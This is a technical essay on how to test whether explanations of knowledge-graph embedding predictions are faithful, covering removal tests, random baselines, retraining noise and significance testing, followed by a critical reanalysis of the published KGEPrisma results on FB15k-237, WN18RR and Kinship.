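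Ordinary evaluations of link prediction exclude test triples containing entities that do not occur in the training data. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) reports that the software library PyKEEN removes 28 of 20,466 test triples in FB15k-237 and 210 of 3,134 in WN18RR for this reason. Nobody expects a model to predict facts about an entity it has no data on. A removal test can delete every training triple that contains an entity and then count the failed prediction in the explainer's favour.

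An experimenter can forbid both the explainer and the baseline to delete an entity's last fact, or can draw random sets that leave each entity of the target with as many facts as the explanation does. The second method works if the explanation contains three of an entity's four facts, but only four sets are then possible, and any two of them share two facts. If the explanation contains all four, it is the only matching set. The experimenter cannot use the removal test to judge the explainer's choice for such a target, and should report these targets separately.

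The experimenter has to combine the deletions for all targets before checking that each entity still has some facts, because two explanations that each leave an entity with some facts may together leave it with none.

### Relation types

An explainer could return a person's birthplace for every predicted nationality without consulting the model. It would probably beat a random draw from the person's facts, because birthplaces matter for many of these predictions. But it would be wrong about everyone whose predicted nationality depends on something else, such as film credits. A baseline that also deletes one birthplace per person would score the same, showing that the explainer adds nothing to a fixed rule.

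Relations can also distort a test that deletes all the explanations together. Suppose 30 explanations each contain a different triple with the same relation, which has only 60 training triples. Deleting those 30 triples halves the data for learning that relation's vector, and every prediction that uses the relation may suffer. A random set of 30 triples from FB15k-237 would include one of the 60 only about once in 150 draws. The matching sampler replaces each triple in an explanation with a random one that has the same relation, from the same pool if possible.

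A study of yeast genetics shows how much a comparison can change when the random facts are of the right type. In *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on 80% of the edges in a graph of genes, chemicals and observed traits. They then added single edges from the remaining 20% and measured how far the embeddings moved. For comparison, they did the same with random edges between any two entities, and with random edges between entities from the same classes as the real edge. They did not delete facts or test explanations.

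One relation links an observed trait to the chemical it concerns. Fully random edges moved the embeddings about 85 times as far on average as real edges of this type, and class-matched edges about 4 times as far. In a rank test, real edges differed clearly from fully random ones (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁴) but not from class-matched ones (p ≈ 0.21). This suggests that, for this relation, the distance mainly separates sensible pairings from nonsensical ones. With only fully random edges for comparison, it would seem to separate true facts from false ones.

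For the relation between genes and their traits, real edges differed strongly from both kinds of random edges. Kronström and colleagues report that, even after class matching, real and random edges differed significantly for most relations. They nevertheless conclude that distance alone is not enough to tell real edges from random ones.

### When matching goes too far

The stricter the matching, the fewer random draws remain, and the more they resemble the explanation. Take an actor with twelve training facts: six film credits, three awards, a birthplace, a place of residence and a native language. The model predicts the actor's nationality, and the country appears in 1,000 other triples. The explanation consists of the birthplace, which is decisive, and one film credit, which is irrelevant. The graph is as large as the training set of FB15k-237, and two of the six films have a similar degree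 to the one in the explanation. From the loosest to the strictest, the samplers are:

| Two random triples from | Possible draws | Chance that the draw includes the birthplace | What a win over the baseline supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole graph | 37 billion | 1 in 136,000 | these facts matter more than average facts |
| facts about the actor or the country | 511,566 | 1 in 506 | they matter more than most facts nearby |
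| facts about the actor | 66 | 1 in 6 | they matter more than the actor's other facts |
| facts about the actor with the same two relations | 6 | certain | this film credit matters more than the others |
| the same, with films of similar degree | 2 | certain | this film credit matters more than that of a similar film |

From the third row on, every draw also has the same shape as the explanation (two triples joined at the actor) and leaves the actor with ten facts.

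The last two rows illustrate the main objection to strict matching. The actor has only one birthplace, so a baseline with the same relations always deletes the same fact as the explanation and does the same damage. Someone who saw only this comparison would conclude that the explainer was no better than chance, although it correctly found the fact that the prediction depends on.

Defenders of strict matching can reply that each row tests a different claim. A tie in the fourth row means that the choice of film credit made no difference, which is true here because the film credit was irrelevant. A win in the third row still shows that the explainer chose well among the actor's facts. On this view, the mistake is to judge the whole explanation by one strict baseline.

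The reply is convincing, but every additional baseline requires more retraining, so experimenters have to decide which properties to match first. They should start with the number of triples, the share of an entity's facts and the complete loss of an entity's facts, because these do damage whatever the triples contain. The pool and the shape should also match if the explainer's design fixes them in advance. Relations should not be among the first properties matched, because choosing the relevant relation, such as birthplace rather than award, is part of what a good explainer should do. A baseline with the same relations is most useful as an additional test of whether the explainer can pick the right fact among several of the same kind.

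## Retraining noise and how many random draws are needed

A model trained twice on the same triples ranks some targets differently. Part of the damage in a removal test would therefore have happened without any removal. The no-removal control measures this part by retraining the model on the unchanged training data with another random seed and ranking the same targets again. Betz and colleagues call this control "Rerun", and Wehner and colleagues call it "Retraining".

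### Top-ranked targets can only stay or fall

Suppose that 100 test triples each have a 50% chance of ranking first in any training run. The original model ranks about 50 of them first, and the experimenter picks those as targets. After retraining, about 25 of the 50 still rank first. The new model also ranks about 25 of the other triples first, so it is as accurate as the old one, but the experimenter measures only the targets. Their Hits@1 falls from 1 to about 0.5, even though no training triples were removed.

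Real targets are more stable than this. For *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin trained each model 20 times with different seeds. On FB15k-237, an average DistMult run ranked the correct answer first for 25% of the test queries, and at least one run did so for 36%. For queries in that 36%, the correct answer therefore came first in an average of 0.25/0.36 ≈ 69% of the runs. Targets chosen because one run ranked them first tend to be ones that many runs rank first, so their chance of staying first should be a little higher than 69%. On WN18RR, the two shares were 44% and 48%, so the average was 92%.

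The control results of Betz and colleagues, averaged over five runs, agree with this estimate. With nothing removed, DistMult kept 79.5% of its targets in first place on FB15k-237 and 98.8% on WN18RR.

An experimenter could reduce the noise by picking only targets that rank first under several seeds, but such targets are unusual. On FB15k-237, Méroué and colleagues found that the correct answer ranked first in every run for 10% of queries, excluding models that rarely succeeded consistently. For the median query in this group, the answer had already appeared 966 times with the same relation in the training data. For queries that no run solved, the median was 5. The stable targets are mostly predictions of very common answers, which a model may make without using any particular fact about the head. On WN18RR, 97.8% of the stable queries had a reversed copy in the training data. Choosing only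 stable targets would make the test more precise, but its results would describe a narrower and partly trivial set of predictions. Keeping the ordinary targets and measuring the noise with a control avoids this problem.

### How much two training runs differ

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, were the first to study predictive multiplicity in link prediction, where models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting answers to individual queries. They tuned six embedding models, retrained each with other seeds, and kept ten retrained versions whose Hits@10 was within 0.01 of the original's. They counted a conflict when either a retrained version or the original, but not both, placed the correct answer in the top ten. *Ambiguity* is the share of test queries on which at least one version conflicts with the original.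 *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single version conflicts with it.

They also proved an upper limit on discrepancy. Let H be the original's Hits@10 and ε the largest allowed loss of accuracy. A new version can gain at most the 1 − H of queries that the original got wrong, and it can lose at most ε more than it gains. Therefore

discrepancy ≤ 2(1 − H) + ε

The limit shows why less accurate models can conflict more, but it rules out very little on the usual benchmarks. For DistMult on FB15k-237, with H = 0.476 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1.06, while the measured discrepancy was 0.12.

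In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin argue that checking only the correct answer misses most of the disagreement. They trained seven models with five seeds each: TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, a graph neural network and a transformer. In separate sets of runs, they varied one of the four sources of randomness, such as the starting vectors, and kept the other three fixed. In another set they varied all four together. They compared the runs with these measures:

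- *Pred-Overlap@K* is the share of the top K answers that two runs have in common, averaged over all test queries.
- *Space-Overlap@K* is the share of an entity's K nearest neighbours, by distance between vectors, that two runs have in common.
- *Consistency@K* is the share of the top K answers to one query that appear in every run's top K.
- *Homogeneity@K* divides the number of answers that appear in every run's top K by the number that appear in at least one.

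On FB15k-237, two RotatE runs shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers, although RotatE's MRR varied by just 0.001 between runs. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and only 54 of the 40,932 queries had the same top ten every time. On WN18RR, the overlap was 2.3 answers out of ten. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to at most about 60% of the queries. TransE was the most stable model. Two of its runs gave the same top answer to at least 80% of queries and shared nearly eight of their top ten answers.

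The next table shows the MRRs from this experiment alongside the ambiguity that Zhu and colleagues measured. The ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds. The two groups trained their models with different settings.

| Model | MRR, WN18RR | MRR, FB15k-237 | Ambiguity, WN18RR | Ambiguity, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.194 ± 0.002 | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 8% | 39% |
| DistMult | 0.422 ± 0.001 | 0.312 ± 0.002 | 17% | 32% |
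| ComplEx | 0.435 ± 0.001 | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 22% | 31% |
| ConvE | 0.410 ± 0.003 | 0.324 ± 0.001 | 22% | 34% |
| RotatE | 0.326 ± 0.039 | 0.288 ± 0.001 | 20% | 16% |

The two experiments differ on which models are stable. On FB15k-237, TransE has the highest ambiguity and RotatE the lowest. The different settings and measures may each explain part of this. Two runs can share most of their top ten answers even when the correct answer is in only one of the lists, and a query counts as ambiguous if even one of ten versions disagrees.

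Removal tests depend on the rank of the correct answer, so ambiguity is more relevant to them than the overlap of whole lists. It still does not capture a fall from rank 1 to rank 2, because both are in the top ten. The overlap measures matter more for the explainer. Two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 shared on average only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. KGEPrisma starts its search from the training triples nearest to the target, so it could well return a different explanation for another run of the same model.

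Varying any one of the four sources of randomness caused about as much instability as varying all of them, and so did training on different types of graphics processor with every seed fixed. Deleting even a few triples changes the order of the rest, so experimenters cannot remove the noise by reusing a seed.

### Noise in a small set of targets

A standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.002 is reassuring only for an average over tens of thousands of queries. Removal tests usually average over 30 to 100 targets. If each of 100 targets stays first with probability 0.795, and they do so independently, the standard deviation of Hits@1 between training runs is

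√(0.795 × 0.205/100) ≈ 0.04

With 30 targets it is 0.07. A difference of a few hundredths between one explainer run and one random run therefore means little.

Betz and colleagues happened to measure this noise. They retrained the model on unchanged data in two sets of control runs, one for their deletion experiments and one for experiments that added false triples. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the average Hits@1 was 0.773 in one set and 0.800 in the other, which is about the difference to expect between two averages over five runs. For DistMult, the two averages were equal.

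### Splitting the drop into four parts

With the no-removal control and both random baselines, an experimenter can divide the total drop into parts. Write M for the mean MRR over several runs, with a subscript for what the experimenter removed. If all targets start at rank 1, then

1 − M_explanation = (1 − M_none) + (M_none − M_global) + (M_global − M_local) + (M_local − M_explanation)

The terms on the right cancel in pairs, so the equation always holds. Its four parts have these meanings:

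- **1 − M_none** is the effect of retraining noise on targets selected for their top rank.
- **M_none − M_global** is the general damage from training on fewer triples.
- **M_global − M_local** is the additional damage from removing triples near the target.
- **M_local − M_explanation** is what the explainer adds by choosing among nearby triples. This reading requires a local baseline that matches the explanation in size and in the other properties that do damage by themselves.

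Betz and colleagues ran the control and a local baseline but no global one, so their results can be split into only three parts, with the middle two combined. The table shows this split for the AnyBURL Explainer. Each method deleted one triple per target.

| Graph | Model | Noise and selection | Random local triple | Added by the explainer | Total drop in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.147 | −0.020 | 0.056 | 0.183 |
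| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.135 | −0.004 | 0.047 | 0.178 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.179 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.225 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.019 | 0.091 | 0.612 | 0.722 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.672 | 0.756 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.002 | 0.097 | 0.726 | 0.825 |

On FB15k-237, between 76% and 80% of the drop occurs when the model is retrained with nothing removed. The total drop for ComplEx is 0.183, which overstates the explainer's effect because it is more than three times what the explainer adds over removing a random local triple. On WN18RR, noise and selection account for less than 3% of the drop, and most of it comes from the explainer's choice of triple.

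The control also helps explain why the MRR of ComplEx fell by 0.35 when Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one random triple per target from anywhere in FB15k-237. Retraining alone lowers MRR by about 0.15 when the filter set is correct. Much of the remaining 0.20 probably came from the filter set error, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different targets.

A part can be negative. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the MRR was 0.020 higher after random local deletions than after no deletions, which is probably noise. Similarly, in some KGEPrisma results, the local baseline did slightly less damage than the global one. Each part is a difference between two noisy averages, so estimating a small part takes many runs.

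The split also understates the explainer's contribution when the noise is large. Suppose 20% of the targets fall to the bottom of the list after any retraining, and a perfect explainer sends every target there. The first part is then 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the explainer, even though all of its explanations were right. When noise alone makes a target fall, we can't measure the effect of removing its explanation.

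### A test based on random draws

To claim that an explainer beats the local baseline, an experimenter has to show that a random choice of triples would rarely do as much damage. The following test does this without assuming anything about the shape of the noise:

1. For each target, draw B random explanations from a sampler that matches the real one.
2. Delete the first random explanation of every target, retrain the model and calculate the MRR of the targets. Do the same with the second random explanations, and so on, which gives B retrained models.
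3. Delete the explainer's explanations and retrain in the same way.
4. Count the draws that did at least as much damage as the explanations, and calculate

p = (1 + number of draws at least as damaging as the explanation)/(B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the explainer chooses no better than the sampler. If that is true, the explainer's result is one more random draw. It is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so its chance of being the most damaging is 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the explainer's own result. Without it, an explainer that beat every draw would get p = 0, which no finite number of random draws could justify.

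The number of random draws, B, limits how small p can be. The smallest possible p is 0.5 with one draw, 0.17 with five, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. Retraining ten times on a single draw with different seeds still leaves B at 1, because all ten runs delete the same triples.

A t-test could give a smaller p-value from fewer runs, but it assumes that the MRRs are normally distributed. That assumption may not hold, because MRR cannot exceed 1 and a random draw that includes a decisive triple can lower it far more than the other draws do. Five runs are too few to check the assumption.

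A small p counts only against the sampler as specified, so the matching has to be right before the count means anything.

### Several seeds for every draw

With one run per draw, the explainer's p depends partly on the seed of its own run. Repeating that run with other seeds shows how much, but the explainer and every random draw should have the same number of seeds when they are compared. An average over five seeds varies less than a single run, so if only the explainer's result were averaged, an explainer no better than the sampler would come out as the most damaging less often than once in B + 1 times, and the test would be too strict. If only the random draws were averaged, the test would be too lenient.

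The experimenter must also fix the number of seeds in advance. Adding seeds until p falls to 0.05, or reporting the seed that gave the lowest p, raises the chance of a false success well above 5%.

All of these runs still depend on one original model, because the explainer examined that model and the experimenter chose the targets from its top-ranked triples. To show that an explainer works for DistMult on FB15k-237 in general, the experimenter would have to repeat the procedure with several original models, each with its own targets and explanations.

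### Pairing the results by target

Removals lower the reciprocal rank of some targets much more easily than others. Suppose one target has an average reciprocal rank of 1.00 after random removals and 0.90 after its explanation is removed, while another has 0.50 and 0.40. Subtracting within each target shows that removing the explanation lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.10 more than random removals do in both cases. If the experimenter instead treats the random and explanation results as two unrelated groups, the gap of 0.50 between the targets hides this effect.

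Pairing removes the variation between targets from the uncertainty of the estimate. It doesn't change the estimate itself, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The test with random draws is already paired, since every retrained model ranks the same targets.

The experimenter can also use the same retrained models to see which explanations did well, by calculating a separate p for each target from its rank after the explanation is removed and its B ranks after random removals. A target that stays first in every run gets p = 1, because every draw ties with the explanation. With 30 targets and 19 draws, up to 1.5 targets would reach p = 0.05 on average even if the explainer chose at random, so one or two successes do not show that the explainer does better than chance.

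### Targets in one model are not independent

If the model is retrained once without the explanations and once without random triples, the results for all 100 targets come from the same two models. This violates the assumption of a standard paired test, which treats the targets as independent observations. If an unlucky seed gives one model a poor vector for the relation "nationality", its predictions may get worse for every nationality among the targets. Joint deletion also makes the results dependent, because an explanation for one target can remove evidence for another.

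A standard formula shows the cost. Let σ² be the variance of one target's result between training runs, n the number of targets and ρ the average correlation between two targets. Then

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.1, 30 targets would provide as much information about the difference between two removals as 8 independent ones, and 300 targets as much as 10. Adding retrained models always improves the estimate of that difference, but adding targets barely improves it once n is well above 1/ρ. An experimenter can estimate ρ from the no-removal runs by comparing the actual spread of the MRR with the spread that independent targets would give.

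Testing more targets is still useful because the explainer may do well on 30 particular predictions and badly on others, which only a larger or more varied sample can show. But the unit to count when calculating p is the retrained model, not the target.

### An invented example and its cost

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter tests an explainer on 30 targets that a model ranks first, and each explanation has three triples. Five no-removal runs give MRRs of 0.84, 0.88, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.84, so the mean is 0.85. Five global random draws average 0.84. Nineteen local random draws, with one run each, give:

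0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.82, 0.81, 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79, 0.79, 0.78, 0.78, 0.77, 0.77, 0.76, 0.75, 0.73, 0.70

Their mean is 0.79. After the experimenter removes the explanations, five runs give 0.72, 0.66, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.70. The drop of 0.30 splits as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Drop in MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and selection | 1 − 0.85 | 0.15 |
| General damage | 0.85 − 0.84 | 0.01 |
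| Damage to the neighbourhood | 0.84 − 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Added by the explainer | 0.79 − 0.70 | 0.09 |

If the experimenter had run the explanation only once, the conclusion would have depended on the seed. A run at 0.72 would have given p = 2/20 = 0.10, because one random draw (0.70) was at least as damaging. A run at 0.66 would have given 0.05, and a run at 0.74 would have given 0.15.

The experimenter therefore trains each of the 19 draws with five seeds as well. Averaging removes much of the seed noise, and the draws now range only from 0.74 to 0.83. None is as damaging as the explainer's average of 0.70, so p = 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest value that 19 draws allow. The training runs add up to:

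| Purpose | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| No-removal control, 5 seeds | 5 |
| Global baseline, 5 draws with 1 seed each | 5 |
| Local baseline, 19 draws with 5 seeds each | 95 |
| Explanations, 5 seeds | 5 |
| Total | 111 |

The total would be 35 runs with one seed per local draw, or 511 with 99 draws and five seeds per draw. Testing every target separately, to avoid interactions between deletions, would take 3,156 runs even with 19 draws.

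With a fixed number of training runs, using more random draws leaves fewer seeds for each. A hundred runs can cover 19 draws and the explanations with five seeds each, or 99 draws and the explanations with one seed each. The 99-draw plan can reach p = 0.01, but its result depends on a single run of the explanations. It suits WN18RR, where retraining hardly changes the target predictions and the explainers' effects are large. The 19-draw plan is safer on FB15k-237, where the explainer adds about 0.05 and seed noise is about as large.

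Using the 111-run design on the three models and three graphs of the KGEPrisma experiment would take 999 training runs for one explainer, while that whole experiment took roughly 810. Several explainers can use the same random draws only if their explanations have the same sizes and come from the same pool. Otherwise each explainer needs its own local baseline, which takes 95 of the 111 runs.

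## The KGEPrisma experiment against its three baselines

Wehner and colleagues compared KGEPrisma and three rival explainers with the no-removal control, a global random baseline and a local random baseline. Neither Betz and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues had run all three baselines, so this experiment is more complete in design than theirs.

Wehner and colleagues first posted the method in June 2024 as KGExplainer, which is also the name of the unrelated explainer by Ma and colleagues. They renamed it KGEPrisma in the revised preprint of 2025. The journal *Machine Learning* published the final version in 2026, with the same faithfulness results as that preprint.

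### MRR and the margin over local random

The experiment covers three embedding models on three graphs. The table gives the targets' mean MRR over ten runs, and lower values mean more damage. The last three columns show the variants of KGEPrisma.

| Graph | Model | Nothing removed | Global random | Local random | AnyBURL Explainer | Data Poisoning | Kelpie | K-Lasso | HSIC-Lasso | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
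| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
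| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Kinship | TransE | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Kinship | DistMult | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Kinship | ConvE | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Subtracting each explainer's MRR from that of the local random baseline gives its margin:

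| Graph | Model | AnyBURL Explainer | Data Poisoning | Kelpie | K-Lasso | HSIC-Lasso | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
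| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Kinship | TransE | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Kinship | DistMult | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Kinship | ConvE | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Average of all nine | | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Average without FB15k-237 | | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Every explainer beats local random deletion in eight of the nine combinations, usually by a lot. The ranking of the explainers is much less clear. HSIC-Lasso and MDI have the best averages, but their lead comes entirely from FB15k-237. On the other two graphs, Kelpie is slightly ahead of all three KGEPrisma variants. The claim that KGEPrisma does best therefore depends mainly on the results for DistMult and ConvE on FB15k-237.

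KGEPrisma is also faster. On Kinship, the AnyBURL Explainer took roughly 10 to 20 times as long as KGEPrisma, and Kelpie took 50 to 200 times as long. The comparison with the AnyBURL Explainer means little, because the user sets how long that method spends learning rules, and Wehner and colleagues set the limit at 100 seconds.

### The spread between runs

The ± figure after each mean in the published tables is almost certainly a standard deviation, although the captions label it a variance. Some of the figures are too large to be variances. For ConvE on FB15k-237, Hits@1 after local random deletion is 0.64 ± 0.43, but numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.64 have a variance of at most 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 0.23, or 0.26 with the usual correction for a sample of ten.

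Even if 0.43 is a standard deviation, it is surprisingly large. If 30 targets each stayed first with probability 0.64, independently of one another, the standard deviation of Hits@1 between runs would be about 0.09. To reach 0.43, nearly all the targets must have lost first place in some runs and nearly all must have kept it in others. For example, three runs at 0 and seven at 0.92 would give a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The correlation between targets, ρ, would be about 0.8, so 30 targets would provide little more information than one.

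The random deletions can't be the reason for these swings, because global random deletion removes only a tiny part of the data and still gives 0.54 ± 0.43 on the same model and graph. Training runs that failed altogether might explain them, as might targets that were near-copies of one another, such as thirty questions about currencies. But either problem should also make the no-removal control vary, and its Hits@1 is 0.71 ± 0.00. That figure is itself odd, because a single run with 30 targets can give 21/30 = 0.70 or 22/30 ≈ 0.73, but not 0.71, and a mixture of the two would have a standard deviation of at least 0.01.

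The number of targets is also uncertain. The journal article and the preprint give 30, but Wehner's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), gives 20 for the same FB15k-237 results. Twenty targets would not produce 0.71 ± 0.00 either.

A rough significance check is still possible, because the standard error of a mean over ten independent runs is the standard deviation divided by √10. For Kelpie with ConvE on FB15k-237, the margin over local random is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.16, so it could well be due to chance. The margins of Data Poisoning and K-Lasso in the same row, both 0.28, are also smaller than two standard errors, as are all six margins for TransE on that graph. The other 45 of the 54 margins exceed two standard errors, most of them easily.

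This check covers only the ten runs as Wehner and colleagues carried them out. The article does not say whether each run used new random paths, new targets or a new original model. If all ten runs deleted the same random paths, they tested only one random draw of paths.

### Global random deletion does more than it should

With one path of one to three triples for each of 30 targets, the global baseline deletes very little:

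| Graph | Triples deleted, at most | Share of the graph | Fall in MRR from the no-removal control (TransE, DistMult, ConvE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 60 | 0.02% | 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 |
| WN18RR | 90 | 0.10% | 0.11, 0.01, 0.09 |
| Kinship | 30 | 0.28% | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 |

The largest fall in MRR is for TransE on WN18RR, from 0.86 to 0.75. For the MRR to fall by 0.11, about three of the 30 targets would have to drop from the top of the list to the bottom. If each prediction had one decisive triple, deleting 90 of the 86,835 training triples at random would remove 0.03 decisive triples on average, about a hundredth of the three needed. Noise is a better explanation, since the fall is only 1.7 times its standard error.

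However, noise alone would sometimes have raised the MRR, and it fell in all nine combinations. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each, all nine would move in the same direction only once in 256 experiments. Deleting a few triples from anywhere in the graph lowered the MRR by 0.06, and moving the deletions next to the target lowered it by only 0.03 more on average, although the move should have had by far the larger effect. Some other difference between the control runs and the deletion runs may be involved. For instance, the control runs may have differed less from the original model than the deletion runs did, which would also fit the missing spread in the ConvE control.

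The gap between the control and an explainer is therefore a risky measure of the explanation's effect. The explainer's margin over local random is safer because the explainer and local random both involve deletions, so a flaw that affects all deletion runs equally cancels out.

### A weak local baseline on WN18RR

Wehner and colleagues expected local random deletion to do more damage than global deletion. On WN18RR, local deletion did slightly less damage with all three models: 0.76 against 0.75 for TransE, 0.92 against 0.91 for DistMult, and 0.67 against 0.65 for ConvE.

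Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on this graph, with a gap of 0.10 to 0.17. A random three-triple path should hit a decisive triple about as often as their single draw, so the gap here should also have been about 0.1. For DistMult, the standard error of the gap is less than 0.02, so a difference of that size would have been easy to detect.

The sampler may be the cause. One target in the experiment is that *Platichthys*, a genus of flatfish, has "fish genus" as its hypernym. The explainers attributed this prediction to a triple that lists *Platichthys* as a member of the same category. "Fish genus" presumably has many members and *Platichthys* only a few triples. If the sampler drew evenly from all paths that touch either entity, nearly all its paths would run through other fish and miss the triple the explainers picked. The article does not describe how the sampler chose paths.

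A local baseline this weak may exaggerate the explainers' margins on WN18RR. The average entity in that graph has about four training triples. Suppose an explainer deletes three of the head's four triples, and one of the four is decisive. Choosing the three at random would delete the decisive one three times out of four and leave an MRR of about 0.25. Kelpie, which can return up to four triples, left 0.37, 0.23 and 0.08 with the three models. Its choices may be excellent, but comparing them with the published baseline can't show whether they are better than a random choice of the same number of the head's triples.

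Data Poisoning is a more convincing case. Wehner and colleagues list KGEPrisma, the AnyBURL Explainer and Kelpie as the methods that give several triples per prediction, which implies that Data Poisoning gave one. It thus deleted fewer triples than the random path and still beat it by 0.34 to 0.60. Deleting one of the head's four triples at random would remove the decisive one a quarter of the time and leave an MRR of about 0.7, whereas Data Poisoning left an MRR between 0.07 and 0.42.

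One comparison between explainers on this graph is also uneven. TransE predicted that the Treponemataceae, a family of bacteria, have "bacteria family" as a hypernym. KGEPrisma explained this with a chain of three triples that runs through the family's order and division. The AnyBURL Explainer found no explanation, and Wehner and colleagues attribute KGEPrisma's success to its localized approach. But they had limited the AnyBURL Explainer to rules with two conditions and allowed KGEPrisma clauses of three steps, so only KGEPrisma could have returned this chain. They add in their preprint that they ran KGEPrisma with the settings that performed best in an ablation study (a comparison of different versions of the method). If that study used the same faithfulness test, this gave KGEPrisma a further small advantage.

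### TransE on FB15k-237 and its self-loops

On FB15k-237, TransE's MRR falls only slightly, from 0.97 with nothing removed to between 0.94 and 0.96 after any of the deletions. Wehner and colleagues looked at the targets and found that most were self-loops, such as a triple that gives Virginia Tech as a campus of Virginia Tech, or one that links Kansas City to itself as a place. They argue that such facts do not depend on patterns in the surrounding graph, and that TransE "simply needs to remember them".

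The first half of this account is convincing, but "remember" can't be quite right, because the targets come from the validation set, so the model never trained on them. TransE more likely learned from other universities that are listed as their own campus. Training on those triples would have shortened the relation's vector until every self-loop with it scored well, and deleting a few triples near Virginia Tech would not undo that.

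We can learn little about the quality of the six explainers from their failure here, since no short explanation could have passed the test. Each model is tested on triples that it ranks first, so TransE and DistMult are tested on different triples from the same graph, and their rows can't be compared to judge which model is easier to explain. The article nevertheless concludes that KGEPrisma "consistently outperforms" the others on FB15k-237 with all three models. With TransE, Kelpie has the lowest MRR, though the difference of 0.01 is meaningless.

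### DistMult on FB15k-237 and the size of the deletions

KGEPrisma's most impressive result is for DistMult on FB15k-237. After retraining, the MRR is 0.84 with nothing removed, 0.82 with global random deletion and 0.70 with local random deletion. It falls to between 0.37 and 0.41 for the three competing methods and to 0.00 for KGEPrisma's HSIC-Lasso and MDI variants. Of the total drop from 1.00, retraining alone accounts for 0.16 and random deletion for another 0.14, which leaves KGEPrisma a margin of 0.70 over local random deletion.

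An MRR of 0.00 is so low that the removal of a few well-chosen facts can hardly explain it. With 30 targets, a single one at rank 6 would add 1/180 ≈ 0.006 to the MRR, and the table would show 0.01. So in a typical run no target remained among the top six answers out of 14,505. One of the predictions was that the net worth of the actor Jesse Eisenberg (called "Jessica" in the article) is measured in US dollars. Even without the facts that favored dollars, the model should still have ranked currencies above other answers. If it had put 20 currencies at the top in random order, its expected MRR would have been 0.18.

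The zero would be explained if the deletions removed every training triple about Eisenberg. DistMult multiplies the head's vector into the score of every possible tail, so an untrained head vector would scramble the whole ranking, including the positions of the currencies. The result would be at or near chance level, about 0.0007. The article does not report how many triples each explanation contained or how many remained for each entity, so it is unknown whether this happened.

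The protocol allows large deletions. For every target, Wehner and colleagues deleted "all grounding triples for the explanation rule or clause". KGEPrisma explained Eisenberg's net worth by three films he acted in, all with budgets in dollars. The clause has two steps, from the actor to a film and from the film to a currency, and it holds for three films, so the explanation has six triples. The random baseline deletes one path of two triples.

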